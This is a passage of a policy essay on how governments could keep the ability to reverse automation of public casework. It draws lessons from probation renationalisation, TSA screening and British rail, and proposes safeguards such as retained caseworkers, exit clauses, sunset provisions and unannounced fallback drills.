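An agency that still has experienced caseworkers could test how often replacement systems repeat a fault. It could build a test system that wrongly refuses claims with foreign records and use it to decide several thousand old claims. It would then set up replacements, some from the same supplier and some from others. It would train half of each group on the faulty system's decisions and the other half only on the law and older human decisions. Caseworkers would establish the right answer to 1,000 further claims, and the agency would count how many each system wrongly refused and how many of those refusals the systems shared.

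If the systems that never saw the faulty decisions made few mistakes, and rarely the same ones, replacing the AI would correct the drift, and the agency would need only a small group of caseworkers to set and mark the test. If systems from every supplier wrongly refused the same claims, the minister would have to return those claims to human caseworkers.

The US agencies that removed Claude could add evidence by publishing, for each system, how long certification took, which tasks went back to staff, and whether errors increased after the change. The Pentagon won't publish much about Maven, but the State Department could have translators compare StateChat's output before and after the switch to GPT-4.1.

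## What insourcing and renationalisation show

Governments have often taken work back from private companies, either by insourcing, which returns a contractor's work to public employees, or by renationalisation, which returns a privatised service to public ownership. Both have moved thousands of workers at a time, so optimists can fairly cite them as the best evidence that governments can reverse delegation. Whether they suggest that automation could also be reversed depends on where those workers came from.

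### How often it happens

In *Privatization and Its Reverse* (2004), Amir Hefetz and Mildred Warner compared what the same US local governments reported in 1992 and 1997 about who delivered each local service. Over that period, the governments had newly contracted out about 18% of services and taken about 11% back in-house. A 2007 paper by Hefetz and Warner found that these figures nearly reversed over the next five years, with 12% contracted out and 18% taken back. The most common reasons for taking a service back were poor quality and disappointing savings.

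American towns therefore treat insourcing as ordinary management. But many of the services in these surveys are jobs like collecting rubbish and repairing streets, and a town can usually hire people nearby who know how to do them.

*The Future Is Public* (2020), a book from the Transnational Institute in Amsterdam, lists 1,408 cases since 2000 in which public bodies took back a service or created a new one, in more than 2,400 cities and 58 countries. Researchers, trade unions and campaigners helped to collect the cases. Because the total includes services that had never been private, and the institute doesn't count privatisations over the same period, nobody can use it to calculate a rate of insourcing. The institute does research but also campaigns against privatisation, so it has little reason to look for reversals that went badly. The list does show that insourcing happens in many countries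 and many kinds of service.

### Probation in England and Wales

In 2014 the British government split the probation service, which supervises offenders in the community. A public body kept responsibility for most high-risk offenders. Twenty-one companies with eight mainly private owners took on the rest, under contracts that began in February 2015, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into changes to Community Rehabilitation Company contracts*.

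By June 2018 a parliamentary committee doubted that this model could ever work. In May 2019 the government announced that it would end the contracts, as the committee recalled in its *Early message to new justice secretary* (2019). The justice ministry planned to end them 14 months early, at a cost of at least £171 million. It also expected to pay the companies £296 million more than the original terms required, according to the National Audit Office's *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019).

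The public Probation Service took over in June 2021, about two years after the announcement. More than 7,000 company employees joined about 11,000 people who already worked in the public half of probation, according to the National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025).

The service has got worse since the government took it back. It met 8 of its 16 targets in the first nine months and 7 of 27 in 2024–25. Inspectors found that staff had adequately assessed the risk of harm in 28% of cases in 2024, compared with 60% in 2018–19, although the inspectorate changed its methods in between.

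The main problem is a shortage of experienced staff. Total staff grew by 20% between June 2021 and March 2025, but the service was 1,479 short of its target for qualified probation officers, the only staff who can handle high-risk offenders. It had met its goal of recruiting 4,500 trainees over four years, but the number of qualified officers rose by only about 1,200 because trainees need up to 27 months to qualify and other officers kept leaving.

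The service also didn't know how many people it needed. In 2024 it checked how long each task took and found it had underestimated the staff needed to supervise offenders by about 5,400. It learned this mostly by asking its officers, and an agency whose AI system had decided every claim for eight years would have no such staff to ask.

Taking the work back was only one cause of this. Both halves of the service were already badly short of staff, the pandemic left a backlog, and the share of high-risk offenders in the community rose from 12% to 22%. The National Audit Office attributes the loss of experience partly to the reunification and partly to the original split. Repairing the service will be expensive. HMPPS (2026), the agency that runs prisons and probation, expects up to £700 million a year in additional funding by 2028–29, nearly half of what probation cost in 2023–24.

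### Airport screening in the United States

Until 2001, US airlines were responsible for screening passengers, and most hired private security firms to do it. After the attacks of 11 September, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it one year to put federal employees at the checkpoints. The agency started with 12 employees. By the end of 2002 it had hired 56,267 passenger and baggage screeners, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls* (2005).

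The TSA hired screeners extraordinarily fast, which raised the cost. It hired a recruitment company before it knew how many screeners it needed, then told the company to open about 150 temporary assessment centres. Two senators asked for an investigation after reports that the company had used resort hotels, including one with a spa in Telluride, Colorado. The contract's ceiling rose from $104 million to $741 million, which is about $13,000 per screener hired.

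In her testimony to Congress, *Aviation Antiterrorism Measures Progress Report*, Stefani (2002) explained that checkpoints stayed open because the TSA took over the contracts with the private firms, at an expected cost of about $1.6 billion. In mid-July 2002 the agency had 2,475 passenger screeners and needed to hire and train more than 7,600 a month. It estimated that staffing an airport took five weeks on average: two to assess applicants, two for them to give notice at their old jobs, and one for classroom training.

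Many of the private screeners did not move to the new agency. At Honolulu, they made up only about 12% of the 500 federal recruits, who also included former soldiers, airline employees and people straight out of school (Daranciang 2002, *Airport meets security deadline*). At Los Angeles, at least 40% of the 1,200 screeners were ineligible because they weren't US citizens (Los Angeles Times, *New Airport Screener Jobs Going Mostly to Whites*). Screening is therefore the best counterexample to the idea that a government can take work back only if the workers come with it.

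The new federal screeners weren't obviously better than the contractors. The TSA kept private screeners at five airports as a pilot, and according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2004), both groups performed similarly in covert tests and both had weaknesses. GAO warned that the results might not hold for other airports. The pilot firms also had to follow federal procedures, so the tests don't compare federal screeners with the private ones of 2001, who needed only 12 hours of classroom training, while federal screeners needed 40.

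Because of the rush, some airports also had too many screeners and others had too few. Berrick (2004) told Congress in *Aviation Security* that about 14% of screeners left each year, and that the agency used overtime equivalent to 2,315 full-time screeners between May 2003 and January 2004.

### British passenger rail

Britain is renationalising its passenger trains. Six operators have moved into public ownership under an act passed in 2024 (Full Fact, *Has the government brought the railways into public ownership?*, 2025). The sixth, Chiltern, moved on 20 September 2026. After that transfer, 10 of the 14 operators contracted to the Department for Transport were publicly owned, and together they ran more than 12,000 services a day, according to the department's *Transfer of Chiltern Railways' services into public ownership* (2026). Great Western is due to follow on 13 December and Avanti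 West Coast in March 2027. The department expects to complete the transfers by the end of 2027.

The transfers have been uneventful, largely because the same people still drive the trains and sell the tickets. It is too early to judge the results. The government claims that publicly owned services perform better on average than private ones, but it is assessing its own operators, as News Anyway's *New timetable adds over 700,000 weekly seats on publicly owned trains* (2026) points out. The comparison also can't separate the effect of ownership from differences between routes. The new timetable will add more than 2,000 services a week, less than 3% of the total.

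A change of owner may also fail to address the cause of the problem. Infrastructure is the biggest source of disruption on Avanti's main line, according to the Department for Transport's *Transport Secretary to nationalise Avanti West Coast services at first opportunity*, and the track was already publicly owned.

### The people who came with the work

Britain has rules that make such transfers easier. Under the Transfer of Undertakings (Protection of Employment) Regulations, known as TUPE, employees who work on a service generally move with it when another employer takes it over. They keep their pay and conditions, and their years of service still count. When the government reorganises public services, it often uses special schemes with similar protections. The rules are meant to protect employees, but they also give the new employer a workforce that knows the job.

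Suppose the invented benefits agency had hired a company with 10,000 caseworkers instead of buying an AI system, and the minister ends the contract in year 8. She may have to pay for ending it early, and she may find that the company had neglected training. But no queue forms, because the same caseworkers continue to decide 20,000 claims a day under a new employer.

Suppose the contractor is an AI supplier with 60 engineers and managers assigned to the agency. TUPE might transfer all 60 into government employment. They could keep the system running, stop its updates and perhaps change what it is rewarded for, all of which would be valuable. However, none of them has ever decided a disability claim. Insourcing the system would end dependence on the supplier, but the system would still decide every case.

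Ordinary insourcing could run into the same difficulty. If an outsourcing company replaces most of its claims staff with AI during a ten-year contract, the government will get back only the remaining staff when it brings the work in-house. A ministry could therefore lose the ability to return to human casework without having decided to automate.

Probation had another advantage, because the public half had supervised the most dangerous offenders throughout. The company staff therefore joined colleagues who still knew how to do the hardest part of the job. Even with 11,000 such colleagues, the service struggled. The invented agency in year 8 would have no caseworkers for new staff to join.

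### What else made reversal possible

Political will mattered in all three cases, and a government could be just as determined about an AI system. Congress passed the airport security law about ten weeks after the September 11 attacks, and rail renationalisation was an election promise. But passengers notice late trains, and if nobody notices that an AI system has drifted, no party will promise to fix it.

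The British government is taking over Avanti's train services at the first opportunity after the company's contract ends, whereas it expected to pay extra to leave the probation contracts early. Contracts with AI suppliers also expire, so a ministry could save money by waiting for its contract to end, but it would still need someone to decide the claims.

Taking a service back is also easier when the state already owns what the service runs on. The British state already owned the railway track, so it could run the trains without first buying a network. For a benefits agency, the equivalents are its case files, records of past decisions and a working copy of the software. Some agencies own these, and others have left them with the supplier.

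In one respect, work is easier to take back from AI than from a contractor's staff, because staff may leave for other jobs before their replacements are ready. The United States had to keep private airport screeners at their posts for months while it recruited their replacements. At Honolulu, the TSA considered the private screeners' applications last so that the checkpoints would stay staffed, and by then it had filled the supervisor jobs, according to Daranciang's *Airport screeners cry foul over Feds' hiring* (2002). An agency can keep an AI system running until all the replacement caseworkers are ready, as long as the supplier cooperates.

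### Could an agency recruit as fast as the TSA?

In about a year, the TSA hired more than five times as many people as the invented agency ever employed. Someone who thinks automation is easy to undo could reasonably ask why a benefits agency couldn't do the same.

The TSA could move so fast because screening is quick to learn. Recruits needed 40 hours in a classroom and 60 hours on the job before they could work independently, according to GAO's *Airport Passenger Screening* (2003). Instructors were quick to train too. By July 2002 the training contractor had 539 instructors who had passed the 44-hour basic course, so the country didn't need thousands of veteran screeners to teach the new ones. The agency could also test screeners easily by sending a fake weapon through the checkpoint and seeing within a minute whether anyone noticed.

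The same should hold for other work that has a short rulebook and where mistakes show up quickly, such as checking identity documents, entering data or counting people for a census. It doesn't hold for probation officers or air traffic controllers, who need years of training. Even for simple work, the agency needs many applicants. In New York, 61% of those who completed the first round of tests failed.

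At the invented agency, 19,000 of the 20,000 daily claims are fairly easy, and new recruits could probably learn to decide many of them in a few months. But the AI system already decides these easy claims correctly, and the minister wants people for the other 1,000.

Recruits could still do much of the work on hard claims. Suppose each one takes a day's work, three-quarters of it spent chasing records. Of the 1,000 people needed, 750 could be recruits with a few weeks' training, and 250 would have to be experienced officials who judge the evidence. An agency that still had 200 such officials could decide 800 hard claims a day almost as soon as the recruits arrived, while one with only 20 could decide 80.

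Fast recruitment therefore works best for an agency that has kept some experienced people. The division of labour would also cause problems, because a recruit who doesn't know what a record is for may ask for the wrong one. And hiring at the TSA's speed is risky when recruits will handle medical files. The TSA processed an estimated 1.7 million applications in 2002, and reports soon followed that its background checks were incomplete, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General.

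### Counting the workers who moved

Researchers could use past reversals to find out how much the transfer of staff matters. For each service a government took back, they would record how many of the new workers had done the job before, how long the job takes to learn, and whether the government had kept running part of the service itself. They would then track the service's quality for at least three years. They would also need to look for governments that wanted to take a service back and gave up, because lists of successes leave those out.

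Researchers could compare US airports if the TSA still has its covert test results and will share them. Every airport had the same deadline and training, but some probably kept many more of their private screeners than Honolulu did. If airports with few experienced screeners did no worse in the tests, experience matters little for screening. The same comparison would be much more informative for services with long training, such as probation or social work. If those services also recovered quickly with mostly new staff, an agency without caseworkers would be easier to rebuild than it seems.

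The closest test would come when a government takes casework back from a company that has already automated most of it. On the transferred employees' first day, researchers could give them a set of real claims to decide without the software and count how many they get right.

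## Designing delegation so that it can be undone

A third view is that an agency's ability to reverse automation depends largely on what it decides to keep at the handover, whereas pessimists and optimists mostly argue about what it could do years later. The law professor Michael Karanicolas argues in The Regulatory Review that agencies automating key functions should plan how to retire their AI systems as part of assessing them. He also wants the public to have a real chance to comment before an agency makes changes it can't reverse. EU law similarly requires banks to plan how to leave any IT supplier that an important function depends on.

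The argument for this view is that keeping automation reversible costs less if the agency prepares beforehand. Just before the hypothetical benefits agency automates, it employs 10,000 people who can decide claims, so keeping 200 of them costs only their salaries. It also has millions of recent human decisions, which are cheap to store. Several suppliers want the contract and will accept terms that the winner would resist in year 8.

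Some of the earlier cases fit this view. Michigan could move fraud decisions to trained staff in 2015 because it still employed such staff, and the State Department could drop Claude within days because it had built its chatbot on several models.

### Officials who still decide claims

Retained staff, the officials who still decide real cases after automation, help with more of the obstacles to reversal than any other measure does. They can notice drift, train recruits and judge a replacement system, and their decisions give the agency recent human examples to compare that system with.

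Each day the agency would give these officials a random share of new claims. Two hundred officials could decide 400 claims a day, or 2% of the total. About 20 of those claims would be hard to check, so each official would get one every ten working days, as often as before automation.

This table compares the cost of retaining staff with the agency's net saving of 700 million euros a year. The rebuilding times come from the training model's original assumptions.

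| Retained officials | Cost per year (million euros) | Share of the net saving | Years to rebuild to 10,000 | Years to reach 1,000, for the hard claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 | 0.2% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 16 | 2.3% | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 40 | 5.7% | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| 2,000 | 160 | 22.9% | 1.9 | 0 |

The first few hundred officials shorten a full rebuilding the most per euro. Going from 20 to 200 officials costs about 5 million euros annually for each year saved, while going from 500 to 2,000 costs about 75 million.

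Suppose the system has fully drifted and does 900 million euros of harm a year. An agency with 200 officials could have people handling all the hard claims 2.7 years sooner than one with 20, avoiding more than 2 billion euros of harm. The extra 180 officials would therefore be worth their cost even if the agency needed them only once in 140 years. They would be worth much less if another AI system could end the wrong refusals within a few months, although the agency would still need some of them to choose that system.

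A group like this shrinks unless the agency keeps recruiting. At the model's rates, 30 of the 200 officials leave every 18 months, and the agency needs about 43 recruits to replace them. Managers will also want to borrow the group when complaints pile up. Parliament could guard against both by requiring people to decide at least 2% of claims, which is easier to check than whether 200 officials are doing casework.

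Airlines face a similar problem, because autopilots do most of the flying. In January 2013 the FAA encouraged US airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, after it noticed more handling errors. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), by Casner and colleagues, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. If casework is similar, officials who only rehearse the procedure will still lose the judgment they need for hard claims.

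The FAA's advice was also hard to enforce. In 2016 the transport department's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to tell how often airline pilots flew by hand. A benefits agency could avoid this problem by recording who or what decided each claim.

### Holding back the money and the permission

The finance ministry usually spends the budgeted savings from automation before anyone knows whether the system works. Parliament could instead keep the agency's budget at 800 million euros for three years and put the unspent 700 million a year in a reserve. It would release the money once outside reviewers had checked a sample of decisions against the original evidence. The first year's reserve would more than cover the one-off cost of 500 million to return the work to human staff in year 2.

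The government keeps this money but has to delay its hospitals and tax cut. Any finance minister who has a bad year will also be tempted to spend it. A smaller permanent reserve might last longer. For example, 80 million euros a year would pay for 1,000 caseworkers to take over the hard claims, if the agency also had standing permission to exceed its headcount ceiling.

Parliament could also add a sunset clause to the system's authorisation, so that it ends on a fixed date unless someone renews it. The minister who wants to keep the system then has to argue for it, instead of its opponents having to argue for removing it. The supplier will probably charge more for a contract that may end early.

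Sunset clauses have a mixed record. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it extended the other two several times. When one of those two came up for renewal in 2015, the deadline led Congress to end the bulk collection of telephone records, but only after Edward Snowden had exposed the practice in 2013.

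The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, contains a weaker kind of expiry. It gives the Commission certain rule-making powers for five years, then extends them for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end of the first period. The Commission has to write a report first, but no vote is needed for the extension. If a benefits agency's authorisation to use an automated system worked this way, it would be renewed even if parliament never considered it.

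A sunset clause that switched the whole system off would not be credible, because no parliament would leave 20,000 claims a day undecided. Parliament could instead require that, after the sunset date, a person check each refusal of a hard claim, which would mean about 800 checks a day. Even if each check took one official a full day, 500 retained officials could immediately handle more than half of them if they dropped their other work.

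### Rules and contracts that others can take over

The agency can publish its rules in a handbook that a caseworker can apply, so that they don't exist only in software. The handbook would include the agency's decisions on questions that the statute leaves open, such as how to count a week of work, and it would prevail whenever the software differed from it. Twenty lawyers and officials could maintain it for about 1.6 million euros a year.

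A handbook goes out of date the first time the software is updated and nobody records the change. To catch this, the retained officials could use the handbook to decide their 400 claims a day while the system also decided them. Only the officials' decisions would take effect, and the two sets could be compared. If the system had drifted fully, it would wrongly refuse about six of those claims a day.

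US guidance addresses part of this. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, tells agencies to share their custom-built AI code with one another, including model weights, unless an exception applies, such as a contract that forbids sharing. Sharing would help another agency's engineers run the system, but caseworkers couldn't use the weights to decide cases themselves.

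The contract should give the agency its case files in a usable format and a working copy of every version of the system. It should also require the supplier to keep the service running during a changeover, at a price agreed beforehand. The best precedent for such terms is the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*), which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025.

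DORA's chapter on *Managing of ICT third-party risk* requires firms to have an exit strategy for every IT service that supports a critical or important function. They must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting their business or harming clients, and must test and review their exit plans. The contract has to include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves to another supplier or its own systems. Before signing, the firm has to consider whether it could easily replace the supplier.

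When these rules arrived, banks would have struggled to reverse most of their critical outsourcing. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks. According to its *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025), 82% of the critical functions that these banks had outsourced to external suppliers were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of those, 95% were also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. So for about 78% of these functions, neither option was easy. The figures date from the end of 2023, so they describe the problem DORA was meant to solve, not its results.

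Banks also had trouble complying with the earlier rules. In 2024 the ECB found that more than 10% of contracts for critical functions broke them, and that 60% of those contracts had not been audited in the previous three years.

Less evidence is available from the period since DORA took effect. In Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a banking supervisor was still pressing banks in March 2026 to close gaps in how they managed suppliers and planned for continuity, and promised on-site checks. Thomas Murray (2026), a risk advisory firm, lists outdated or untested recovery plans among the findings of Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin. DORA is therefore good evidence that a legislature can demand exit plans from a whole industry, though it does little so far to show that the plans would work.

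The agency could also give a second supplier a tenth of the claims, at a cost of, say, 10 million euros a year in duplicated work, so that it never has to start a replacement from nothing. The protection would disappear if one supplier bought the other or if both built on the same AI model. DORA requires banks to consider whether their suppliers are closely connected and how long their subcontracting chains are. The ECB found an average of four subcontractors per contract.

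Short contracts help too. Natalie Buda Smith of the Library of Congress described AI as "more like a utility than a capital investment", according to Will's report of the October conference. She wanted suppliers to adapt as the technology changes, and agencies can demand this more easily when a contract will soon be up for renewal.

### Practising the fallback

Canada launched Phoenix with an untested contingency plan. Eurofi's summary of an industry discussion recommends frequent drills that involve senior managers and go beyond compliance on paper.

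The invented agency could switch off its AI system in one of its ten regions for a week, without warning the regional managers. The region receives 2,000 claims a day, and the 200 retained officials could decide 400 of them. After five days, the system would come back on to a backlog of 8,000 claims, which would have waited three working days on average. Even if each day of waiting did 19 euros' worth of harm, the total harm to applicants would be less than half a million euros.

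A drill can reveal problems that aren't in any plan. For instance, the tribunal might accept files only in the system's format, or the officials might lack permission to order payments. A drill also produces figures that the agency can publish, such as how many claims people decided and how many they got wrong.

Drills become less useful when managers learn to pass them. Managers may ask for a quiet week in August, move the best officials to the region beforehand or give officials only the easy claims. An outside body should therefore choose the week and the region.

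### Someone outside the agency who can order a reversal

The Australian and Dutch governments carried on for years after lawyers and ombudsmen warned them. A body with the power to order a reversal could prevent some of that delay. It would need access to the files, reviewers who can decide claims from the original evidence, and a leader the minister can't dismiss. Fifteen reviewers would cost about 1.2 million euros a year. The body should also be able to order a partial reversal, such as having people check refusals of hard claims, because it would rarely dare to order a full one if that meant stopping every payment.

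Governments have created powers that come close to this. When someone doubted that the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) could make agencies stop using AI that broke OMB's rules, OMB (2024) replied that the AI in Government Act supported such orders. But OMB is part of the White House, so it can't be relied on to stop a system the president wants to keep.

In the EU, the AI Office can demand access to the AI systems it supervises, fine their operators and have systems withdrawn from the market. National authorities supervise most other systems. But these powers concern breaches of the AI Act, so they might not apply to a system that complied with the act but misapplied a country's benefits law.

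An outside body can also become less effective. The government may cut its budget or appoint someone agreeable, and reviewers lose their skill if they only read reports. The agency could lend the body retained officials for a year at a time, which would keep the body's knowledge current but make it somewhat less independent.

### What the law requires now

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, disregard or override their outputs, and stop them safely. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits.

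The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties. For benefit systems, Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027. If a system was already in use before then, its supplier and the public authority using it have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly sooner. A government that automates in 2026 could therefore run a system for almost four years before the article applies.

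Even then, Article 14 requires a way to stop the system but not staff who could take over its work. The Omnibus also clarifies that the act's general duty to support AI literacy does not require employers to guarantee any particular level.

The US guidance deals more directly with stopping the use of an AI system. Under the rules Vought issued in April 2025, an agency must have a plan to discontinue a high-impact AI use that performs badly, and must end the use if it can't adequately reduce the risks. It must also "safely discontinue" uses that don't meet the minimum practices, such as testing and monitoring. A separate procurement memorandum requires contracts to let the agency evaluate the system regularly, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

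These rules have large gaps:

- An agency needs a fail-safe only "when practicable" and consistent with its existing practices.
- Agencies only have to consider contract terms that prevent lock-in.
- The rules don't cover software whose behaviour people have fully specified, so a program like Robodebt's would fall outside them.
- The agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

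The waiver matters most for reversal because the more an agency depends on its system, the more easily it can argue that enforcing a requirement would impede its operations. An agency with no caseworkers would have the strongest claim to an exemption. The chief AI officer, whose job includes promoting AI in the agency, also decides each year whether the waiver remains valid. However, the agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary, which gives outsiders something to challenge.

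### Where the shut-off figure comes from

PYMNTS's claim that fewer than a third of federal agencies have a documented kill-switch procedure almost certainly comes from Market Connections' *From Adoption to Accountability* (2026), a two-page white paper on a March 2026 survey. In that survey, 29% of respondents reported having such a procedure. According to Government Executive's *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger* (2026), the survey polled more than 200 technology executives across government. The 29% is therefore a share of executives, several of whom may work for the same agency, although the white paper often writes "agencies".

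The software company ServiceNow sponsored the survey. Both the white paper and a ServiceNow executive quoted in the article recommend a "control tower" for AI. The article discloses that Government Executive and Market Connections have the same owner.

The figure is also less alarming than it sounds, because many of these executives had no agents to switch off. Only 15% said they had fully or partly implemented agentic AI, and another 22% were running a pilot. The white paper doesn't report how many of the 29% with a procedure were in these two groups, so the share of executives with running agents who had one could be anywhere from almost none to nearly all.

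More worryingly for reversal, only 8% reported a defined framework for responding to incidents and 6% one for governing suppliers, while 44% said their contracts with AI suppliers covered liability. IT Brief UK reports that in a European survey by the professional association ISACA, 59% of 681 respondents didn't know how quickly their organisation could stop an AI system during a security incident, and 21% said it could do so within half an hour. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* describes similar gaps at banks.

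### Cost, paperwork and rivals

An agency that automates to save money can afford these measures, though agencies short of money will object that they can't, as Rudolf Rojas of the US Agriculture Department did about keeping a human in the loop. For the invented agency, 200 retained officials, a second supplier, the handbook and the outside reviewers would together cost about 29 million euros a year, or 4% of the saving. An agency that has already lost its experts would pay more, because it would first have to find and train new ones.

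Paying these staff is harder to keep up in years when nothing goes wrong. A finance minister looking for cuts will see 200 people doing work that a machine does for an eighth of the price. The agency can best defend their jobs by showing that they are useful, for example by publishing the system's error rate, which can't be measured without their decisions.

Another objection is that safeguards often aren't followed in practice. Karanicolas notes that risk assessments depend on agencies' good faith, and he expected the Trump administration to waive requirements it found inconvenient. Many US agencies had already deployed high-impact AI without all the required information about risk controls. But *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces minimum practices that both the Biden and Trump administrations adopted, so such rules can survive a change of government.

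Some safeguards are also harder to fake than others. An agency can write an exit plan in a week and never look at it again, but it can't easily pretend that its staff decided 400 claims yesterday, because the applicants would know whether an official had called them. Where money is short, retained staff and surprise drills therefore deserve priority over plans and assessments.

Finally, governments may fear falling behind rivals that skip the safeguards. This is a serious worry for armed forces, but a benefits agency has no foreign competitor for its applicants, and a 4% smaller saving won't decide which economy grows faster. A supplier that offers no exit terms can underbid its competitors, but the ministry can deal with this by requiring the same terms from every supplier, as DORA does for financial firms.

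Ministers also compete when their government rates them on speed, as the United Arab Emirates does. The UAE cabinet could add the results of unannounced drills to that rating.
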